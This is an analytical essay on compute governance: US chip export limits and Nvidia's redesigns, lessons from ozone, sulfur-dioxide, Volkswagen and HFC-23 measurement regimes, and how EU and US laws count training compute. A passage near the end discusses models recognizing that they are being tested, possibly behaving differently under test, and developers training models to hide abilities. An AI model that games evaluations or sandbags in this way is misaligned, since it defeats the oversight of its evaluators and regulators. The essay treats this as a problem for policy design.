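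Chinese companies bought the H20 anyway because of its memory bandwidth, shown in the last column of the table. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, and the 2023 limits did not cover it. To write one token of an answer, a chip has to read every parameter that the model uses for that token. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, fills 70 gigabytes. An H20 reads that in 17.5 milliseconds and an H100 in 21, while the arithmetic takes either chip less than half a millisecond. For a single user, the H20 therefore writes about 57 tokens a second, 19% more than the roughly 48 written by the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China.

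The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone. By the same arithmetic, which ignores the memory each conversation takes up, an H20 reaches its limit at about 37 simultaneous users and 2,100 tokens a second, while an H100 reaches its limit at almost 300 users and 14,000 tokens a second. The H20 was therefore good for quick answers and long documents but mediocre for serving many users cheaply.

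The gap in the rule mattered more as training methods changed. From late 2024 developers increasingly trained models to reason by having them write huge numbers of attempted solutions and rewarding the good ones. A model writes those attempts the same way it answers users, so memory bandwidth became useful for training too. In December 2024 the bureau limited the bandwidth of advanced memory chips sold separately, but it exempted memory already packaged with a processor, as in the H20.

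### Control by letter in 2025

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a limit to give China AI capability, "I'm going to control it the very next day". In practice, the A800 was on sale for almost a year before the 2023 rule stopped it, and the H20 for more than a year.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed an export license, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the letter, and it wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and supply commitments.

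Nvidia then built another chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under the 1,400 GB/s limit the letter had reportedly set. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies showed little interest in the card because they hoped Washington would allow something better.

In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to license the H20 after all, although the chip had not changed. In August President Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15% of the revenue. Few H20s went to China, however, because the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying them. In December Trump offered China the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP and 20% more memory bandwidth.

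### The January 2026 rule

The rule that carried out this offer took effect on January 15, 2026. It left the old limits in place but added a second, higher pair. Officials now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and they still presume a refusal for anything more powerful (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*).

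This time the government fitted the limits to existing chips. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits. AMD's MI325X, the bureau's other example, has a TPP of about 20,920, which is 0.4% below the TPP limit. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is far above it.

An applicant must also certify a long list of conditions. The total TPP of the chips sent to China may not exceed half that of the same chips shipped to American customers, and the exports may not delay American orders. The buyer has to screen its customers, including anyone who rents the chips remotely, and keep out military users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, or a representative sample of them, before they are exported, a big change from relying on the manufacturer's stated specifications. The testing requirement also brings the chips, most of which come from Taiwan, into the United States,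 where the government can charge a 25% tariff.

A chip qualifies only if it is already on sale in the United States, a condition that Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets as excluding chips designed solely for export. A company can therefore no longer reduce a chip's performance to 20,999 just to sell it in China, though it can still design one that falls below the 2023 limits and needs no license.

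Nvidia has continued to design chips to fit the export limits. By October 2026 Chinese customers had ordered more than six million of its new RTX PRO 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Three large internet companies accounted for more than half. Nvidia sells the card for workstations, a use the 2023 rule treated leniently, but Stan reports that the three companies plan to use it mainly for running AI models. Few customers will get their full orders soon. Nvidia told partners to expect 5 to 10% of what they ordered, and a November Tom's Hardware headline, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, gives a lower figure.

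### What has been approved and shipped

The US government has approved ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports a limit of 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 in all. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports up to 100,000 each, most of which must stay outside mainland China. A company running 75,000 H200s at half of peak performance could reach 10^26 FLOP, the US reporting threshold, in about a month.

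Actual sales have been much smaller. In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that interim chief executive Colette Kress announced the halt on November 17 without giving a reason.

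By then China was limiting imports of the chips more tightly than the United States was limiting exports. China wants its companies to depend less on American technology and has let in only small batches, with several internet companies receiving about 10,000 chips each. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That estimate is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in licensed sales Nvidia reported, which would come to only $4,000 per chip. An H200 normally costs well over $20,000, so either most of the stockpile is missing from those sales or the estimate is too high.

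These figures are weak evidence of whether the January conditions would work at higher sales volumes, because the Chinese government has kept purchases low. Some chips also reach China illegally. Since November, a separate rule has covered chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.

### Compliance or evasion

Nvidia's defense is that companies may sell any chip that falls within the published limit. When it launched the A800, it said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. This was true. A company cannot obey a purpose that officials left out of the rule, and if selling a chip with a score of 4,700 is wrong, officials should set the limit below 4,800.

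Nvidia also argues that strict limits backfire. Its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they had cut the company's share of the Chinese market for AI data center chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Huang called giving up that market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). When Trump agreed to H200 sales, Nvidia said that having officials vet each commercial customer would "strike a thoughtful balance" (Fortune, 2025).

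The opposing view is that a redesign defeats the rule, even though it breaks no law, if it lowers the restricted number but preserves the chip's usefulness for advanced AI. Officials chose to limit numbers such as link speed because they hoped these would track that usefulness. Critics of the H200 sales add that any powerful chip, licensed or not, helps Chinese developers catch up.

Nvidia designed both the H800 and the H20 to fit a limit, but only the H800 is a clear case of measurement gaming. It kept all of the H100's arithmetic performance, which is what training mostly needs, while the H20 lost 85% of it. The H20 is a case of gaming only if the government also meant to stop China from running models well, and the 2023 limits contained nothing to that effect. Being close to a limit proves very little, because a chip at 99% of the permitted TPP provides 99% of what officials had already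 decided to allow. The problem both times was that a company could keep, or even improve, a useful feature without raising the number that the rule limited.

### Choices for whoever drafts the next limit

A drafter who sets several limits has to decide whether a product must exceed all of them or only one before the rule applies. If it must exceed all of them, as in 2022, its maker will avoid the rule by cutting whichever feature the product needs least. If exceeding one is enough, cutting a single feature no longer works, but the rule covers more harmless products. Dropping the link test in 2023, for example, put a gaming card under export control.

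A limit on one measure of chip performance leaves the others uncapped, as the H20 showed. The MIRI draft treaty counts its limit of 16 H100-equivalents by peak performance, so someone could lawfully keep 106 H20s outside monitored facilities, with as much memory bandwidth as about 127 H100s. That bandwidth would not help much with an ordinary training run, but it would help a great deal with running a large model in secret, so a treaty meant to prevent that would need to limit bandwidth too.

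The notification band was supposed to let officials review chips just below the limit, but Nvidia kept its new data center chips below the band and redesigned the RTX 4090 even though that card needed only a notification. When a notification can end in a refusal, a company planning years of production will treat the bottom of the band as the real limit. Under the MIRI draft, many developers would probably likewise stop just short of 10^22 FLOP, where they would start to need approval. That would be acceptable if runs of that size are harmless, but a drafter should choose the lower threshold as carefully as the upper one.

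The hardest choice is between published numbers and official discretion. A published number lets companies plan, but they can also design around it for a year or more while officials write the next rule. Officials can stop a chip overnight by letter, but they can also reverse that decision quickly, as they did with the H20 within three months, and outsiders cannot easily check their reasons. Discretion also lets companies and politicians pressure the officials who decide. Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. One compromise would be to publish a limit and let officials block a new design for a few months, with the block lapsing unless they amended the limit.

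## Choosing where to measure: production quotas, smokestack monitors and laboratory tests

A regulator can often measure the same pollution at several points. A refrigerant leaves the factory in a tank, spends fifteen years inside a refrigerator and then leaks into the air. A government could count it at any of those stages. Older regimes measured at factories, in smokestacks and in test laboratories, and also used companies' own reports of the gas they had destroyed. Each choice made some kinds of evasion easier than others.

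### Counting chemicals at the factory: the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the upper atmosphere, sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Inspectors would have had to check hundreds of millions of appliances to measure CFC emissions at the source, but a small number of chemical companies made almost all the CFCs. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol therefore capped each country's production and consumption.

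The treaty gives "production" and "consumption" technical meanings. *Article 1*, in the United Nations Environment Programme's current text, defines production as the amount made, minus any amount destroyed by approved methods or used entirely as raw material for other chemicals. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. A government can calculate consumption from factory and customs records without knowing who used the chemical or when it will escape.

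Some of these chemicals damage the ozone layer far more than others. Under UNEP's *Article 3*, each country multiplies its tons of each chemical by an ozone-depleting potential, which is 1 for the common refrigerant CFC-12, and adds up the results for each group of chemicals. Suppose a country makes 1,000 metric tons of CFC-12 and 500 of CFC-113, of which 200 become feedstock. It also imports and exports small amounts.

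| | Metric tons | Ozone-depleting potential | Weighted tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 produced | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| CFC-113 produced, without the feedstock | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| CFC-115 imported | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| CFC-12 exported | 300 | 1.0 | −300 |
| **Consumption** | | | **1,000** |

The country's production is 1,240 weighted tons and its consumption is 1,000. It can meet a tighter cap by cutting whichever chemical in the group is cheapest to give up.

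In 1987 the Montreal Protocol's member countries agreed only to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. They tightened the schedule several times as substitutes appeared, and gave developing countries ten to twenty years longer for most chemicals. SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures* lists most of these dates.

| Chemicals | Main use | Developed countries stop | Developing countries stop |
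|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | Fire extinguishers | End of 1993 | 2010 |
| CFCs | Refrigerants, sprays, foam | End of 1995 | 2010 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Solvent, feedstock | End of 1995 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | Solvent | End of 1995 | 2015 |
| Methyl bromide | Fumigant | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs | Temporary substitutes for CFCs | 2020 | 2030, with a small allowance for old equipment until 2040 |

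Countries have ended about 99% of the production and consumption that the treaty counts. Since about 2000, the level of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica has fallen by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Based on a 2022 international assessment, the WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

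The size of the ozone hole would have been a poor thing to regulate, because it varies with the weather and a government cannot hold a factory responsible for that. After a small hole in 2025, the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, as ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports. NOAA (2026), the US agency that helps measure the hole, attributes the increase to the weather and still considers the long-term recovery on track.

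The secretariat calculates the official totals from annual reports by the governments that the treaty regulates, as OzonAction's *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* (2016) explains. Outsiders can check these totals by comparing one country's exports with another's imports, which should match. This helps to expose smuggling. Scientists can also measure how much of each chemical is in the air, which is how the illegal production of CFC-11 was exposed in the 2010s.

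### The exemption for feedstock

UNEP's copy of the original 1987 treaty has no deduction for feedstock. Member countries added one in 1990 because a factory that turns carbon tetrachloride into something else uses it up, so very little should reach the air. In 1994 the treaty's technical panel estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5% of what they produced, and it expected total losses to shrink.

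Both expectations, steady feedstock use and a 0.5% loss, were wrong. After the last general phase-out of carbon tetrachloride in 2010, scientists still found emissions of tens of thousands of tons a year, far more than the official loss rate could explain. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates the loss at 4.3% for carbon tetrachloride and 3.6% for most other feedstocks. The 3.6% consists of 2.5% during production, 0.5% during distribution and 0.6% during conversion into the final product. The use of these feedstocks also grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Together, the higher loss rate and the growth in use give emissions about nineteen times what a planner in 2000 would have expected.

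The growth comes partly from the treaty's success, because chemical companies need carbon tetrachloride to make the refrigerants now replacing those that replaced CFCs. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist and co-author of the study, says in Winn (2026), *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*, that production has "pretty much ceased" except for feedstock.

Reimann and colleagues projected emissions to 2100 with losses at today's rates and with losses of 0.5%. At today's rates, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes return to their 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066. The delay could be six to eleven years, depending heavily on how fast feedstock use grows. The projection holds production of several important feedstocks steady after 2034. If all feedstock use instead kept growing until 2050 as it did in the past decade, the delay would be well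 over ten years.

A seven-year delay is small compared with what the treaty has achieved, and it doesn't by itself justify banning feedstock. If well-run plants can keep losses to 0.5%, better equipment would solve most of the problem. The mistake was to exempt feedstock use because its emissions were small without requiring anyone to measure whether they stayed small. Countries had to report how much feedstock they made, but the treaty set no limit on how much of it leaked.

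### Monitors in the smokestack

The Acid Rain Program, the American cap on sulfur dioxide from power plants, measures pollution where it enters the air. Companies can trade their allowances or save them for later years. Instruments in the stack of every coal-fired unit measure the concentration of sulfur dioxide and the flow of gas each hour, and multiplying the two gives the mass emitted. A large unit that releases 60 million cubic feet of gas an hour containing 500 parts per million of sulfur dioxide emits about 2.5 tons of sulfur dioxide an hour.

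Small and clean units may use simpler methods, such as calculating emissions from the fuel they burn. This exception does little harm. In a related program covering many of the same plants, only 20% of units had continuous sulfur dioxide monitors in 2021, but those monitors measured 99% of the emissions, according to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2023).

Companies send their data to EPA every quarter, and the agency checks it for gaps and inconsistencies. When a monitor fails, the operator has to fill the gap with a substitute value. That value rises with the length and frequency of the failures, up to the maximum the unit could have emitted, so a broken monitor tends to cost its owner money. Operators also have to test their monitors regularly against a reference method, and EPA found in reviews that the monitors were more accurate than the rules require.

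At the end of the year, a plant has 60 days to buy any allowances it still needs. After that, it owes a penalty for each ton of emissions not covered by an allowance. EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet* lists the penalty as $2,000 per excess ton in 1990, adjusted for inflation to $3,152 in 2006. The plant must also surrender an allowance for each excess ton. A plant that was 100 tons short in 2006 would have owed $315,200 and 100 allowances, whatever its reasons, and EPA would not have had to prove any harm. Under EPA's *40 CFR Part 77 Excess Emissions* (1993), paying the penalty does not protect the owner from other action under the Clean Air Act.

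EPA (2015) reports 100% compliance for 2009, and EPA's *SO2 and NOx Emissions, Compliance, and Market Analyses* (2015) reports "perfect compliance" for 2012. Compliance was also 100% in 2020 and 2021. By 2021 the plants' sulfur dioxide emissions had fallen to 936,000 tons, 94% below their 1990 level.

The recent part of this record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cap no longer constrained the plants. The final cap was 8.95 million tons a year, more than nine times what they emitted in 2021. They had over 71 million unused allowances, enough for 76 years at that rate, and an allowance cost less than a dollar. Much of the fall in emissions came from cheap natural gas and from stricter rules adopted later. Late 2005 was a harder test, because allowances reached about $1,600 a ton and plants had a real reason to cheat, yet compliance stayed nearly complete. A plant that fell short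 owed a penalty of about twice the market price and still had to surrender the missing allowance, so buying allowances was cheaper than breaking the rule.

Monitors alone don't guarantee honest reporting. China also requires them in its power plants, and tightened its sulfur dioxide limits in 2014. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the monitors' readings with satellite measurements. The two agreed in regions with looser limits, but in the regions with the strictest limits, the monitors showed large reductions that the satellites did not confirm. The American program had similar instruments, but also audits, a rule for missing data and allowances that plants could buy to lawfully exceed their original allocation.

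### Cars that recognized the test

In the laboratory test for a new car model, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds and instruments collect the exhaust. Using the same pattern every time makes results comparable but also makes the test easy to recognize.

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software designed to detect emissions tests. The software used the steering angle, speed, running time and air pressure to work out whether the car was probably on laboratory rollers. The car ran its controls on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which cause smog and lung disease, at full strength during a test and scaled those controls back on the road.

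The tests that caught Volkswagen were meant to show European governments that diesel cars could be clean in ordinary driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned them and expected American models to be clean because American limits were stricter. West Virginia University got the contract, worth about $69,387 according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who did the work.

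In the spring of 2013 the researchers put portable instruments in three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, and drove them around California. They took one car nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and also tested the two Volkswagens in a California state laboratory, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. Both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The limit was 0.07 grams a mile, so the worst readings were about 2.5 grams a mile. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments or the route were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high readings.

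Official checks had missed this. EPA tested only a few dozen cars already in use each year, and carmakers tested others, but these tests also took place in laboratories, where the software could detect them from the same signals.

The researchers reported the gap in May 2014, but its cause was not immediately clear. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a voluntary recall that December, but California's regulators retested the repaired cars and still found high emissions. The regulators refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained the discrepancy. The company's engineers admitted to the software on September 3, 2015, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the university center that ran the tests. The case covered about half a million cars in the United States, and Volkswagen later acknowledged that 11 million worldwide had such software. Fines, repairs and settlements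 have cost the company more than €30 billion.

Illegal software accounted for only part of the difference between diesel vehicles' NOx emissions in the laboratory and on the road. ICCT (2014) found that 15 new diesel cars emitted, on average, about seven times the European NOx limit over 97 trips and 6,400 kilometers. Several manufacturers had designed cars that performed well under test conditions but badly outside them. Diesel vehicles worldwide emitted about 13 million tons of NOx in 2015, while their laboratory results implied 8.6 million. Trucks and buses caused 76% of the excess, according to the Stockholm Environment Institute.

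The European Union added an on-road test for new car models in 2017. At first it let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to allow for instrument error. The margin was generous, but carmakers now had to control emissions on ordinary roads too, where a test is much harder for software to detect.

### Paying for gas destroyed: the HFC-23 credits

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a little HFC-23, which does not harm ozone but is a very strong greenhouse gas. Burning it is cheap, and under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries and Russia could earn carbon credits for doing so. They could sell these credits to companies and governments with their own emissions targets.

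The accounting treated a ton of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide. A factory making 1,000 tons of HCFC-22 could produce up to about 30 tons of HFC-23 as a by-product, worth 351,000 credits. At $10 each, the credits would bring in $3.5 million, roughly twice what the factory could get for the HCFC-22. Destroying the HFC-23 cost well under $1 a credit.

The scheme for developing countries limited how much HFC-23 could earn credits, but *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that two plants produced less of the gas when they could not claim credits for it. The Russian projects offered a clearer test because their rules changed. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined every Russian project that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 or SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas. All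 of them raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once the extra gas could earn credits.

The meters at the incinerators may have been perfectly accurate, but they could not measure how much gas the factory would have produced if nobody had paid to destroy it. Whoever pays for a reduction has to estimate that baseline, and the seller can often influence it. A cap on emissions would have avoided the problem, because under a cap a factory gains nothing by making more waste and then destroying it.

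The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting these credits in 2013. China and India, which made most of the world's HCFC-22, then started programs to have factories destroy the HFC-23 anyway. Stanley and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that these programs should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017, but air samples showed that emissions had risen. In 2018 they reached 15,900 tons, the highest on record, equivalent to about 186 million tons of carbon dioxide under the credit scheme's accounting.

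Either factories had destroyed less gas than governments reported, or someone was making HCFC-22 without declaring it. Global measurements alone cannot show which. The gap has since narrowed but remains large. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam et al., 2024) found that emissions peaked at 17,300 tons in 2019 and fell to 14,000 in 2023, still about five times what countries had reported for 2021. By 2023 the Kigali Amendment, an addition to the Montreal Protocol, required countries to destroy the gas as far as practicable. The paper's measurements also showed higher emissions from eastern China than had been reported, and other known sources could explain only a small part of the difference.

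### Where to put an AI meter

Counting chips at the factory would take few inspectors, since TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. But while a cap on CFC production also caps the eventual damage, because each ton can escape only once, a chip keeps computing for years. At half of peak performance, a million H100s could complete more than 150 training runs of 10^26 FLOP every year. A factory count is still useful, because inspectors who can find only 90,000 of the 100,000 chips that left the factory know that 10,000 are missing.

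A counter inside each chip would show how much the chip had computed, much as a stack monitor shows what a plant has emitted. It would have to withstand its owner's attempts to disable it, and a rule for missing data would help here too. Regulators could treat any chip that stopped reporting as if it were running at full speed. If a cluster of 10,000 H100s stopped reporting for a week, its owner would then be assigned 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the threshold for the ban in the MIRI draft treaty, so few owners would let their counters fail often.

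Data centers already have electricity meters. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. At half of peak performance, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 78 gigawatt-hours, and even at full speed it would take 39. A site with H100s that used 20 gigawatt-hours in a year cannot have completed such a run in that time. A site that used 500 might have trained several such models or only answered customers' questions, and regulators couldn't tell which from the meter reading. Sulfur dioxide is harmful whatever the plant was doing, but to enforce a limit on training, regulators need to know what the electricity was used for. The conversion from energy to FLOP also changes with each generation of chips, so they would have to keep updating it.

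Today's AI laws rely mostly on developers' reports of their own training compute. The Montreal Protocol shows that self-reporting can work, but scientists could check the reported figures because all the emissions end up in the same atmosphere. For training compute, the nearest substitute for that check is a second set of records from someone with different interests, such as the cloud company that billed for the chips or the utility that supplied the power. But large cloud companies increasingly develop models themselves, so their records would not always be independent.

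Governments sharing out a limited amount of compute could repeat the problem with the HFC-23 credits. Basing each developer's allowance on its recent use would give every developer a reason to increase its use before the count. Rewarding companies for training runs they claimed to have canceled would have the same effect. A fixed ceiling or an auction of allowances would avoid both problems.

Tests of the finished model matter most for capability thresholds like those in Amodei's plan, but a model might defeat them much as Volkswagen's cars defeated emissions tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Recognizing a test does not mean behaving differently in it, but a model that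 did both could pass without its developer having written any defeat software, so investigators might find no engineer who could confess to cheating. A developer could also train a model to hide an ability that would put it above the threshold.

Evaluators can make their tests harder to recognize, but examining what the model does in ordinary use is closer to driving the car around California. Outsiders would need access to customers' conversations, or at least to a sample with the names removed, and companies and customers will resist this. Examining customer use also comes too late for a threshold meant to stop a dangerous model before release. To enforce that kind of threshold, regulators would need to see how the model behaves while its developer's own engineers are using it for real work.

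## Counting training compute: what the rules include and what they miss

There are two ways to calculate a model's training compute: from its design or from the chips that trained it. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the two results differ by about 16%. A bigger source of disagreement is which parts of a model's development belong in the total.

### Two ways to calculate the total

The rule of six operations per parameter per token comes from adding up two steps of training. For each parameter, the model does one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, to process a token, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

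The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, overstating the total by a factor of 18.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, note that Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. Meta reports 30.84 million chip-hours, or about 78 days on that many chips, and utilization of 38 to 43%. At 40%, the calculation is:

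16,384 chips × 6.78 million seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The parameter formula gave 3.8 × 10^25. Part of the difference is that the formula ignores the work of relating each token to the others in a long text. When Erben and colleagues include that work, they get 4.06 × 10^25. Across 23 models whose developers disclosed enough to use both methods, they found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

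Utilization is the weak point of the chip method. Developers usually calculate it from the tokens processed per second and the operations each token needs, so the figure already depends on the parameter count. An inspector with only chip records would have to guess the utilization. Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20 to 60%, which puts Llama 3.1's training compute anywhere from 2.2 to 6.6 × 10^25 operations.

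The inspector would also need to know the bit length of the numbers used in training. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers. From V3's 2.79 million chip-hours, and assuming 40% utilization, an inspector would estimate 4 × 10^24 FLOP at the chip's 16-bit speed and 8 × 10^24 at its 8-bit speed. Unlike the export rules, the EU makes no adjustment for bit length, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can reach the same total in about half the chip time.

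One of the Commission's examples shows how much a guess about chip utilization can distort a compute estimate. For an unnamed model with one billion parameters and 370,000 H100-hours of training, the Commission assumes 50% utilization and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The chip-hours match those of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives 6.6 × 10^22 for that model, a tenth as much. The EU treats 10^23 as the usual starting point for a "general-purpose" model, so the two methods put this one on opposite sides of the legal threshold. They would agree only if the chips had run at about 5% of their peak speed.

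Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures, so that a large gap prompts questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical way to verify such reports.

### What the EU counts

The European Commission published its rules for counting training compute in July 2025, in the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

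| Developers must count | Developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Their own later fine-tuning and other training | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |
| Generating private synthetic data, including examples they discard | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing models whose weights they combine | Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one |
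| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |

A developer has to estimate its total training compute before the main run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to pass 10^25 FLOP. The estimate may be off by 30%. A company that expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore doesn't have to notify the Commission, although the true figure could be 1.17 × 10^25. This margin matters little when passing the threshold leads to paperwork, but a ban would have to specify whether a developer may proceed when the threshold falls within the error range. If the top of the range had to stay below 10^25, the estimate itself would have to stay below about 7.7 × 10^24.

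The Commission has a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it cannot find or estimate the original figure, it instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that third is 3.3 × 10^24.

This exempts the many businesses that fine-tune models lightly, but the allowance grows with the compute used to train the original model. A third of Llama 3.1's total is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama, three times what DeepSeek used for all of R1, and stay below the threshold. A company that used the same amount to train a new model would have to notify the Commission. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute,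 without any of them crossing the threshold. The one-third threshold is only "indicative", so the Commission could still decide otherwise.

A hard limit could cap the sum of the compute used to train the original model and the compute used to modify it. That would close the gap, but it would make it illegal for a hobbyist to fine-tune a downloaded model already at the limit. The rule would need a small exemption, which should be a fixed number of FLOP instead of a fraction.

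### California, New York and the changes of 2026

California's rule is much shorter, with no equivalent of the one-third rule or the 30% margin. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the 10^26 total covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". Like the EU rule, this prevents a developer from splitting its training into stages and counting only the largest. The definition does not settle how to treat synthetic data or distillation.

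California's definition counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. The EU Act mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer who trained a model with whole-number arithmetic could argue that its total under the Act was close to zero. Researchers have built experimental models that replace most multiplications with simpler operations. Future reviews of the California definition must consider, among other things, the "external verifiability" of whether the law covers a model, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

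New York briefly had the broadest definition. Its original law also covered models made by knowledge distillation from a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at half of peak performance, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause applied to distillation runs that used as little as about a twentieth of the main compute threshold. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 removed the clause and matched the definition to California's.

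In Europe the argument has been about where to set the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

### Learning from another model's outputs

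Distillation is the hardest gap to close because it can transfer a lot of ability with little compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek took an existing model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by an early version of R1. The resulting model solved 73% of the problems in AIME, an American mathematics contest. When DeepSeek trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, it solved 47%.

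If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the original model, over four thousand times as much. New York's clause would not have covered this training even if R1 had been above the state's threshold, because 8 × 10^20 FLOP costs about $900.

A law could add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, but Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of that compute a student has inherited. A developer who buys answers from a rival's model may not know how much compute was used to train it. The web also contains a lot of text written by chatbots, so a strict rule would cover almost every new model. A workable definition could include deliberate distillation above some small quantity of data, but enforcement would depend mostly on the teacher's operator noticing unusual customers.

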